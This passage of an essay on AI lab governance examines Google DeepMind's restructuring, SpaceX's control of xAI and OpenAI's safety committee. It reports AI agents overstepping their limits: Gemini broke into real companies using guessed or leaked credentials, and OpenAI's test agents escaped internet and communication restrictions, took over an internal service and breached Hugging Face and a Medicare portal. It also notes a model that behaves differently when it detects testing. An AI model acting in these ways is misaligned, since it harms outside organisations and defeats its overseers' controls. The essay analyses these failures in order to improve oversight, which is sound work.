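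Alphabet's directors would find it hard to argue that they had no need to ask about AI's hazards. Alphabet is a Delaware company, so they owe the same oversight duty as the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing, and AI is a major part of its business. Alphabet expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). A court would still be taking a new step if it treated the misuse of an AI model like the listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream.

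### A new leader with the final say

On 5 August 2026 Alphabet announced that Hassabis would give up daily leadership of Google DeepMind. He became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over operations, including the development of Gemini, as Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reported.

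Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Indian Express and based on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development, that Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months because it trailed rivals in internal tests in areas such as coding. In April, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who no longer holds an executive title, had urged hundreds of the lab's employees to move faster. Most staff learned of the change of leader when it became public. The next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told them that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Reuters described the changes as further eroding DeepMind's autonomy, which Google had been reducing since 2014.

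Kavukcuoglu had already overseen model development for more than a year before the new titles, and leaders told staff that daily work would stay the same. But Google told Reuters that he would now have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind. Hassabis had sometimes opposed projects that could have brought Alphabet more revenue, although his allies at Google deny that he neglected the business. Kavukcuoglu's task is to catch up, and in November he told the Financial Times that being at the frontier was "priority zero".

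Google has not explained how Kavukcuoglu's final say as head of the lab fits with the framework, including whether he can overrule the governance function when it refuses to accept a model's risk. If he can, the manager with the target would also judge expensive safety advice, which is the arrangement Andrew Hopkins criticised at BP. Kavukcuoglu might still judge well. Hassabis also had commercial duties, and nothing public shows how often either man has faced such a refusal.

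### Moving the responsibility team

One of the teams that moved was the responsibility team, roughly 90 people whose work includes testing models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported on 28 August that the team would join Google's global affairs organisation in early September. The move brought it closer to the staff who handle lobbying and public policy.

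Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that they also worried about access. Google replied that the team's resources and access have not changed.

The move takes the team further from the developers and from the developers' targets. Distance from the developers is a loss, because a tester who works beside them may hear that a training run has gone strangely, or that the next model will arrive three weeks early, before anyone writes it down. Formal access to the finished model does not replace such conversations. Even within the same division, ATG's trainers and programmers each knew half of what they needed to know about jaywalkers.

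Distance from the targets could help, because testers have less to fear from delaying the lab head's launch if he no longer sets their pay and promotion. An invented calculation shows how the two effects might combine. The team prevents a problem only if it finds it and then keeps pressing until somebody fixes it.

Share of problems prevented = share found × share the team insists on

| Situation | Found | Insists on | Prevented |
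|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the lab | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Outside, with slightly worse access | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Outside, with much worse access | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Outside, with slightly worse access and new pressures | 70% | 60% | 42% |

With these numbers, if moving outside the lab makes a team bold enough to insist on 80% of the problems it finds, the move helps as long as the team still finds more than 60% of the problems. The last row is the most worrying, because global affairs staff need good relations with governments and the press, and a frightening test result can make their work harder. Toyota's quality group in Japan, which also had to deal with the regulator, held back warnings from its own testers in California.

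Global affairs could also be a good place for the team. People who deal with governments every day may understand better than engineers how much harm a company suffers when a hazard it concealed becomes public. They may also already have influence with Google's top executives. But Hopkins recommended a technical function for BP, and global affairs is a policy department. Which department the team belongs to matters less than whether it can stop or delay a release, which Google's assurance about resources and access does not address.

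Two figures would help settle the argument. The first is how many days before the planned launch the team received a near-final model, before and after September. The second is how often the team asked for a delay or a further safeguard, and how often it got one. If the team had fewer days after September, its access changed, whatever the policy on access was.

### The breaches in Irregular's tests

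In May 2026 Gemini entered the computer systems of three real companies during a test of its hacking abilities run by Irregular, a contractor that several AI developers use for such tests. In one case its target was a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and Gemini guessed a password to the real company's service. In the other two it searched the web for the company's name, found login details that other companies had publicly exposed, and used them. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reported Google's confirmation on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal published the story.

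Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also broken into real systems. For weeks the break-ins looked like separate accidents. On 18 September, Irregular confirmed that they were all part of one issue and that it had told the developers about it in late July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| Late July | Irregular informs the developers |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its cases |
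| August | OpenAI's and Meta's cases are public too, and journalists identify Irregular as the common supplier |
| 18 September | Google confirms its cases after the press report |

Anthropic went public within days of the notice, and Google about seven weeks later. Constantin (2026) notes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Google was the last of the four labs to do so.

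The delay mattered less if the three companies already knew. They needed the information most, so that they could change passwords and look for damage. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said Google had made sure they knew, and a spokesperson said it had notified the authorities. Neither gave dates in the published remarks. Irregular said it had fixed all known problems on its side weeks before. If these accounts are accurate, Google's silence was less dangerous than that of Cruise, whose cars stayed on the road with the same fault.

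But others could have used the information too. Anyone else who runs such tests could have checked whether their own systems were properly closed off from the internet. Regulators and the public were arguing that summer about how far AI companies could police themselves, and they didn't know about one of the four cases. Google may have needed some of the seven weeks to investigate. It announced the case only after a newspaper story, so it is impossible to know how much longer it would have waited otherwise.

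Irregular's warning came about two months after the breaches, and it is not clear when Irregular itself noticed them. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's cases went back to April. If somebody had caught the fault then and told every customer, Gemini's breaches in May might not have happened. A shared contractor is well placed to warn all its customers, as a head office is to warn its subsidiaries, and four companies depended on Irregular to do so.

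OpenAI traced its cases to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The test systems had live internet access, but the models had been told they were in a simulation. BP and Transocean had a similar misunderstanding over the pressure test at Macondo. Constantin concludes that one badly configured test is a problem of supplier management, whereas four laboratories losing control of four models would have been evidence of what AI can do.

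That is right about the cause, but it understates the models' responsibility. Gemini used other companies' login details to get into their systems, and a careful human tester would have stopped to ask whether those companies were part of the exercise. Adkins herself said that the breaches "highlight the importance of training powerful AI models to act responsibly", and that the model had stopped in all three cases. That is reassuring if it stopped because it recognised a real company, but not if it had simply finished its task or had nothing left to try.

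Nobody outside Google knows how far the news spread within the company. Irregular's notice arrived within about two weeks of the change of leader, and the responsibility team was preparing to move while the cases were still secret, but there is no evidence that the reorganisation slowed the disclosure. The framework commits Google to learn from incidents in its risk areas and requires important changes in a safety case to be reviewed again. It sets no deadline for reporting a breach during testing and does not specify who should receive the report, though laws may do so.

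### Gemini 4 and the speed of AI research

The first large test of the new arrangement came quickly. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and withheld it from the general public for the time being. Google was trying to catch up when it limited its best product, which counts against the fear that commercial pressure now decides everything.

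Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. It covers each of the framework's risk areas and includes testing by outside organisations. According to thezvi's newsletter review, *Gemini 4 Argon*, the report runs to 217 pages, and Google could not rule out that the model had reached several of the thresholds. So testing of weapons risks evidently continued through the move. The report cannot show whether the team had the same access as before, since much of the work on Argon probably took place while the team was still in the lab.

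The review also found reasons to read such a report with caution. Google switched between two older models when making comparisons, always in a way that made Argon look better. Argon was also much more likely than its predecessors to notice that it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the people running the tests may sincerely understate the danger, and reporting within the group cannot correct that error.

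The councils face a harder question about AI that improves AI. A model reaches one of Google's critical levels when it has helped make AI progress substantially faster than it was historically. The October report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. On 30 November the Financial Times published its interview with Kavukcuoglu. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves* (2026) summarises him as attributing faster model development to advances in self-improvement and promising that people would continue to oversee the process. By then Google had released three more Gemini models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon.

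Both accounts can be true. The interview came later and covered newer models, the quotations reached most readers second-hand, and "faster" may mean much less than "substantially". The head of a lab also has reason to sound confident when talking to a financial newspaper. Still, if he believes that self-improvement is speeding up his models, the governance function should ask whether Google has come closer to the threshold since October.

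Assessing this threshold requires knowing how long each stage of the work now takes, how much of it the models do, and how that compares with earlier years. The framework allows Google to use such internal evidence, which is likely to be better than any test for this threshold, but the developers hold it. A chemist in any department of the company can test a model's knowledge of toxins, but a global affairs team that wants to know how fast research is moving has to ask the developers, whose success is measured by that speed.

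## xAI inside SpaceX

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, a chatbot and the family of AI models behind it. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Musk also runs, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. About three months later, Musk announced that xAI would stop being a separate company, whereas Google reduced DeepMind's autonomy over more than a decade. The directors ultimately responsible for Grok now also oversee rocket launches and a satellite internet service.

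### Which company answers for Grok

xAI was not a subsidiary of SpaceX before the merger. Musk controlled both companies and was chief executive and a director of each. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its share prospectus dated 3 June, supplies the dates of the two mergers below.

- **28 March 2025:** xAI acquired X, the social network that now carries Grok.
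- **2 February 2026:** SpaceX acquired xAI's holding company, and X with it.
- **May 2026:** Musk wrote that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI. Mint described this as restructuring ahead of the share sale.
- **11 June 2026:** SpaceX set the price of its shares at $135 and expected trading to begin the next day, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

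It is not clear whether SpaceX completed the dissolution. *S-1/A#1* (2026), SpaceX's prospectus as amended on 1 June, still defined xAI as X.AI Holdings LLC and its subsidiaries. Devin Kim, a former engineer, sued on 9 June and named X.AI Corp. as a defendant alongside SpaceX. Neither document is conclusive, since a lawsuit can name a company that is closing down, but together they suggest that some xAI companies still existed that month. Musk may have been thinking mainly of the brand and the management, which a group can merge quickly. Transferring the contracts, leases and permits held by its legal entities takes longer.

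SpaceX calls Grok its own product, but in the prospectus "we" means SpaceX and all its consolidated subsidiaries. When SpaceX discloses that "we" face investigations over Grok, investors cannot tell which company the regulators are investigating. Investors may not care, because the losses end up in the same accounts, but the distinction might matter a great deal to someone harmed by Grok. If an xAI company still runs the service, that person may have to show that SpaceX was involved, as David Chandler did with Cape, before SpaceX has to pay. If SpaceX has merged the xAI companies into itself, it has taken on their liabilities directly.

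Governments do not always respect the boundaries between companies. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the local assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not own at the time. SpaceX therefore had a financial reason to follow what Musk's other companies were doing long before it bought any of them.

### What SpaceX told investors

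Companies write prospectuses to warn investors about threats to their money, so they mention hazards to the public mostly as possible causes of lawsuits and fines. In its prospectus, SpaceX was fairly frank about Grok's hazards. It said that the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode, which have fewer restrictions, carried heightened risks, including exploitative or nonconsensual imagery. It disclosed investigations into allegations that people had used its AI to make explicit images of others without consent and to sexualise children. It also acknowledged that it might not find or fix every problem with its AI in advance.

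Some of the inquiries directly concern what companies know about the hazards they create. The US Federal Trade Commission had asked SpaceX's AI business and other companies how they evaluated the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. To answer, someone has to find out what testing was done, and that information could also be useful inside the company.

American law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign such a registration statement. SpaceX's directors would therefore find it hard to claim, as Warren Anderson did after Bhopal, that they could not imagine the danger. But a list of risks does not show how often Grok produces harmful material or what its testers found before the latest release.

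SpaceX had also set aside $530 million by December for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. American accounting rules generally require a company to record such a loss once it is probable and the company can estimate it. SpaceX's directors can therefore learn about harm from Grok without a safety specialist, because victims sue, lawyers estimate the cost and auditors check the estimate. This process is slow and only works for hazards that have already hurt someone. If Grok could help a person make a weapon, for example, the accounts would not reflect that hazard until somebody tried to make one.

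The prospectus is less reassuring about the organisation. SpaceX wrote that it was still building a management team for its AI business and controls suited to a larger company, and that "many of these steps are not yet complete." It listed "loss of knowledge" among the risks of integrating an acquired business. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group objected because the amended prospectus of 3 June did not disclose that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March. SOC advises union-affiliated pension funds and owned no SpaceX shares. People who built a model may know which tests it failed early on and which nobody ran. Union Carbide's plant at Bhopal also lost trained staff, though over several years.

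### Controlled-company status

Nasdaq, the stock exchange that lists SpaceX, calls a company "controlled" when one person or group has more than half the votes for its directors. Musk was to have about 82.4% of those votes after the share sale. Most of his shares are Class B, which carry ten votes each, while the public bought Class A shares, which carry one. For example, if a founder owns 40 of a company's 100 shares and only those 40 carry ten votes each, the founder has 400 of the 460 votes, or 87%.

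A controlled company does not have to follow several of Nasdaq's rules. Dastin, Kerber and Wang reported for Reuters in April 2026 that SpaceX would still need an independent audit committee.

| Requirement | Ordinary listed company | Controlled company |
|---|---|---|
| Most directors are independent | Yes | No |
| Independent directors choose or recommend candidates for the board | Yes | No |
| Independent directors make up the pay committee | Yes | No |
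| Independent directors make up the audit committee | Yes | Yes |

SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the original prospectus of 20 May, already said the company intended to use some of these exemptions. None of the rules in the table concerns physical safety or AI, so an ordinary listed company could also do without a safety committee. The exemptions matter indirectly, because they allow most of the board to depend on the chief executive they are supposed to question.

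The lack of an independent pay committee may matter more than it seems. At BP's Texas City refinery, the bonus formula gave far more weight to cost than to safety. The goals for Musk's pay that Dastin and colleagues describe include a market value of up to $7.5 trillion, a colony of a million people on Mars and enormous data centres in space. These goals reward him for expanding AI quickly. An independent committee might have chosen the same goals, but it would have been better placed to add a safety condition.

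A controlled company may have a board without a majority of independent directors, but it doesn't have to. Meta is also a controlled company, and most of its directors are independent. SpaceX expected to have eight directors, of whom only Musk and Gwynne Shotwell, its president, were executives. The other six may still not be independent of Musk. Ira Ehrenpreis, for example, also sits on the board of Tesla, Musk's car company, and SpaceX warns that such ties may create conflicts of interest.

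Musk has enough votes to choose the whole board. Only the Class B shareholders can remove him as chairman or chief executive, and he owns most of the Class B shares. A director worried about Grok can ask for its test results and argue for a delay, but the board could not enforce one for long if Musk was determined to prevent it.

### What Texas law asks of directors

SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's oversight duty does not apply to its directors. They owe duties of care and loyalty, but Texas law presumes they acted in good faith and on an informed basis. Anyone suing them must overcome at least one of the law's presumptions and then prove that they breached a duty through fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law.

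Directors who received a warning about Grok and deliberately suppressed it might still lose such a case. It would probably be harder to win against directors who never arranged to receive warnings, which was the main complaint against the board of Blue Bell, the ice cream company. This is an inference from the wording of the Texas statute, which a court might read differently.

Few shareholders could bring the case. SpaceX's bylaws require anyone suing on the company's behalf to hold at least 3% of its shares, alone or with others. SpaceX values that stake at about $53 billion.

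Value of all the shares sold in the offering = 555.6 million × $135 = $75 billion

Minimum stake as a share of the offering = $53 billion ÷ $75 billion = 71%

A group of investors would thus need nearly three-quarters as many shares as SpaceX sold to the public. Musk has more than enough shares, but he is unlikely to sue a board that he chose. The bylaws also rule out class actions and jury trials in disputes between shareholders and the company. SpaceX notes that a federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas corporation, but that others may still challenge the rule.

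Shareholders face a similar obstacle if they only want to propose something, such as an annual report on Grok's safety. They must have held 3% of the voting shares for at least six months, and they must seek support from holders of 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk have less than 18% of the votes combined, so anyone making a proposal would have to ask him for support.

These limits apply to shareholders. Regulators can still investigate SpaceX, and its employees and the people its products harm can still sue it.

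### Devin Kim's allegations

According to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, Kim joined xAI in 2024. He worked on post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text, and later led work on research tools. He sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County, California, three days before SpaceX's shares were due to start trading.

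He says he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety while developing Grok. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch story, says he was particularly worried that Grok could encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a safety presentation he had planned to give to its leaders. He argues that his concerns were justified because Grok later produced hateful posts and compared itself to Hitler.

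TechCrunch's *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (2026) likewise presents this as Kim's account. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when the first reports appeared. An employer can have other reasons for dismissing someone who has raised concerns, and filing just before a huge share sale pressures a company to settle. But much of the account should be easy to check. Emails would show what Kim told his supervisors, and calendars would show whether he had a presentation scheduled and who was going to attend.

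If the account is accurate, Kim's warnings got as far as his supervisors, and his dismissal prevented him from taking them higher himself. His job depended on the managers he was criticising, which is the weakness Andrew Hopkins saw in BP's reporting lines. This happened about five months before SpaceX bought xAI, so it would be wrong to blame SpaceX's size or its interest in rockets for his treatment, even if his complaint is entirely true. xAI had its own board at the time, and nothing in these reports suggests that the board heard from him.

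### From subsidiary to part of the parent

According to the prospectus, SpaceX owns xAI, and Musk's time on xAI's board ended with the merger. xAI's holding company also changed from a corporation into a limited liability company, which does not need a board of directors. xAI therefore probably no longer has its own board, which would leave nobody at the top of the company whose only job is to think about Grok and X.

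Merging a subsidiary fully into its parent also has an advantage, because it puts the parent's own assets at risk. The owner of the hypothetical $20 million subsidiary had no financial reason to study the hazard or buy an expensive safeguard, but a parent that ran the plant itself and could afford the damages would have reason to do both. This effect is probably smaller for SpaceX, because xAI already had substantial assets to lose before the merger.

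SpaceX might also bring better safety habits to the AI business. Its engineers work with machines that can explode, and regulators can delay or refuse approval for the next launch after one fails. A new version of Grok needs no such approval in the United States. It is unclear whether SpaceX's launch engineers have influenced how the AI staff test their models.

The idea that AI staff are now further from the directors is also an inference, but a plausible one, because a board that oversees rockets, satellites and AI has less time for each. Removing a legal boundary doesn't by itself bring staff and directors closer. Uber's directors were distant from ATG even though no legal boundary separated them. But SpaceX's chairman ran xAI for almost three years, so at least one director should know Grok very well.

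That advantage could become a weakness if the other seven directors learn about Grok mainly from Musk. They would hear only what he chose to pass on, as with the head of the holding company in the solvent plant example. Musk also has the strongest incentive to expand the AI business. The other directors would be much better informed if the people who test Grok could brief them directly.

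## OpenAI's safety committee and its joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. A committee of the Foundation's board can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. At SpaceX, by contrast, the man who runs the AI business also chooses the board that oversees it.

The parent companies in the earlier cases had financial reasons not to act on a subsidiary's hazards. OpenAI's parent exists partly to address such hazards, but it can do so only if it learns of them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models. People inside OpenAI had seen early signs of trouble since May, and nothing public shows that the safety committee knew.

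### A parent with a quarter of the shares

The current structure dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object in return for commitments. The main texts are the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

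The Foundation held only 26% of the company's equity when the deal closed, but it controls the company through a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint directors. It can also remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. No other group described so far has such a rule.

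However, the Foundation has a lot of money at stake. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, values the Foundation's holding at roughly $190 billion. If delaying a model cut the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.9 billion on paper. In March, it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. The committee's members may not take such losses into account either, but outsiders can't easily check whether they do.

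In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are officially all of humanity, so somebody outside the corporate group can at least complain. This partly fills a gap in the *Caremark* duty, which is of little use when the parent is the only shareholder able to sue.

### What the committee can see and stop

Peters reported in The Verge in September 2024 that the Safety and Security Committee had four members. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

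All four were still on the Foundation's board in September 2026, and all except Kolter were also directors of the company. If the committee's membership has not changed, three of its four members help run the company they oversee. D'Angelo also has a commercial tie to OpenAI, since Not For Private Gain describes Quora's chatbot platform as a major OpenAI customer.

The two boards overlap even more. Nine of the Foundation's ten directors, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also sat on the company's board. If the Foundation considered dismissing the company's whole board, nine of its ten directors would be voting on their own jobs. OpenAI promised that by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. It had not named one by early September, and the two directors it added in July joined both boards. Under the California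 agreement, this person must be a "current" director, so keeping the promise would probably still leave eight of the ten on both boards.

Directors who sit on both boards learn more about the company than outsiders. But as committee members they may have to judge something they approved as company directors. The California agreement requires them to take annual training on their two sets of duties. The company's own chief compliance officer provides this training together with outside lawyers.

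On paper, the committee has considerable powers. It oversees safety and security in the development and release of models, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee.

Because the committee belongs to one company and the models to another, the California agreement also requires a contract between the two. The contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the model-owning company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has to send the contract to California's attorney general but has not published it, so outsiders do not know which actions the right covers.

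The right to information is narrower. As chair, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. This prevents the company from briefing its directors and leaving him out. But if managers don't tell the directors about an incident, this clause gives Kolter no right to hear about it. The unpublished contract may give him broader rights to information.

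The committee could also look for information itself. The company must lend the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable. The committee could presumably use this to get its own analysts, who would read test results and talk to engineers. They would give the committee a second source of information, as the Baker Panel's monitor did for BP's board.

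There is no public evidence that it has done so. Not For Private Gain found no Foundation staff working on oversight of the company, although the Foundation had hired people to give away money. It also quotes Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 that the company is the part that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so his remark may be weaker evidence about oversight than the campaign thinks.

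The same trial produced the best evidence that the committee does something. Kolter testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that on many other occasions its requests for more data had delayed a model and nobody had resisted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic named Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The two delays are some evidence that it has, but they would be stronger evidence if Kolter had said when they happened, how long they lasted and what the committee was worried about.

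### Who decides what reaches it

Two other groups handle a decision about a dangerous model before the committee oversees it. The first is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, this group assesses what frontier models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. The leaders are the second group, and they make the decision.

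The leaders also brief the committee, and Peters reported in 2024 that they would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. The leaders therefore have a large say in what the committee knows when it reviews their decisions. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended a delay and the leaders overruled it, the committee would need to know about the disagreement, but the leaders would have a strong incentive to present the matter as settled. Neither attorney general's published terms give the group a way to report directly to the committee.

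It is not even clear which decisions reach the committee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three stages. The company first trains and tests a model in isolation, then lets employees use it, and finally releases it. Each step forward requires a safety review. Decisions about whether the protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. Under that wording, OpenAI could send the committee every decision or only the ones its leaders find difficult.

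### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability. Unlike the breaches in Irregular's tests, this one began in OpenAI's own research systems. The agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another, but they found ways to do both. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Based on the technical report, the table shows what OpenAI's staff knew before and after the break-in.

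| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not get the news to the leaders who would handle the July incident |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using a message board | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
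| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal service | Rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI had learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 20 July | Responders connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in | Told Hugging Face, and went public the next day |

The third row is the most surprising, because no corporate boundary separated the people involved. The leaders handling the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board, or did not grasp what it meant, even though a team had seen it in May and the company's responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs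 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

The committee first appears in the public record on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls and their effects. Three days later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. OpenAI has not published the date on which it first told the committee, or whether the committee had heard anything in May, in June or on 5 July.

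The safety committee's decisions are not public. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports these as the company's own measures. The company restarted the large run on 28 August. The committee may have demanded the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards. Two days before the restart, OpenAI published a summary of the incident, which does not mention the committee, and a technical report, which mentions it only in general terms.

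If the committee had known what the responders knew on 5 July, the restart two days later would have been the obvious thing to question. It is less certain that the committee could have prevented the restart. OpenAI never intended to release the experimental model that did most of the damage, so a power to halt releases would not have applied. The agreements also let the committee require lesser measures and oversee model development, which probably covers pausing a test, but this depends on the unpublished contract.

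A board committee cannot respond to such incidents hour by hour. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but part-time directors might not be able to meet in that time. They could more usefully decide in advance what must happen before a stopped test restarts, and then check that staff follow the rule.

OpenAI has since written stricter rules for its staff. After the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also promised clearer rules on which teams must respond and who can approve a restart. Its published plan does not specify when anyone must tell the committee.

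### Medicare and GPT-6.1 Astra

Less is known about the committee's part in two other episodes. In June 2026 OpenAI's models accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

It is unclear when the committee heard about the portal, or whether it had any say in when OpenAI told the government. The committee was already overseeing the review of the Hugging Face breach in August, so OpenAI had an obvious occasion to raise the portal then. A veto over releases would not have helped Medicare's officials, who needed somebody to call them, but the committee could have asked whether anyone had.

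The second episode looks more like a success. In late September OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. Her explanation, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, does not mention the committee. In November OpenAI again described holding the model back as its own choice.

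The committee may still have influenced the decision, because managers who expect a refusal have a reason to withdraw a model before they ask for approval. This would leave no record of a veto. The company may instead have shelved the model for reasons unrelated to the committee. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what the Safety Advisory Group recommended and whether the committee saw the test results before or after the company's leaders decided.

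### The board OpenAI shared with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had earlier set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks, with the power to stop a release. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was building OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company could expose the public to a model that the other considered unready. Microsoft did not control OpenAI, so neither company could give the other orders, much like partners in a joint venture.

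In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that some colleagues believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the joint board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

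A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the Indian test had used any OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft's first release based on GPT-4 came in early 2023, after a predecessor of the joint board had approved it. Microsoft later acknowledged that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, which confirms the central point of Kokotajlo's partly second-hand account.

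OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. According to Keach Hagey's account in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025, an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in a hallway and asked about the test after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Either Altman knew about the test by then and did not mention it, or the joint board's members had failed to tell him that one of the two companies had bypassed them.

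Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents, she found that it had approved only one.

The joint board could refuse a release but had no reliable way to learn that one was under way. Kolter's right to attend meetings would not have solved this, because it lets him hear only what the directors hear, and in those six hours nobody told them about India. The Baker Panel's monitor had the opposite problem, since he could find out that a repair was overdue but could not order it.

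A right to be told has to specify who must report, which events they must report, and by when. If OpenAI's safety staff had been required to tell the committee within two days whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, the committee would have heard by the end of May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. It might have misjudged the news, as the responders did in June, but it would have had several weeks to ask questions.

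Such a rule has a drawback, because OpenAI runs a huge number of tests and four part-time directors cannot read about every oddity, so somebody has to choose what to send them. If the rule covered only "serious" incidents, the on-call staff who decided on 27 June that the test could continue would probably not have reported it. The person on call can tell whether an agent got out onto the internet without judging how much it matters.

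## What AI laws and company frameworks require groups to know

OpenAI's safety committee is based partly on the company's agreements with two attorneys general, but laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union cover frontier developers in general. These laws specify which events a developer must report, to whom and how quickly. Their main purpose is to inform governments and the public, and they contain very little about what companies in the same group must tell one another.

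### Five sets of rules

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final amendment to the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The three laws share most of their wording. The European Union's AI Act is older and broader, and developers can sign its code of practice to show that they comply. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary.

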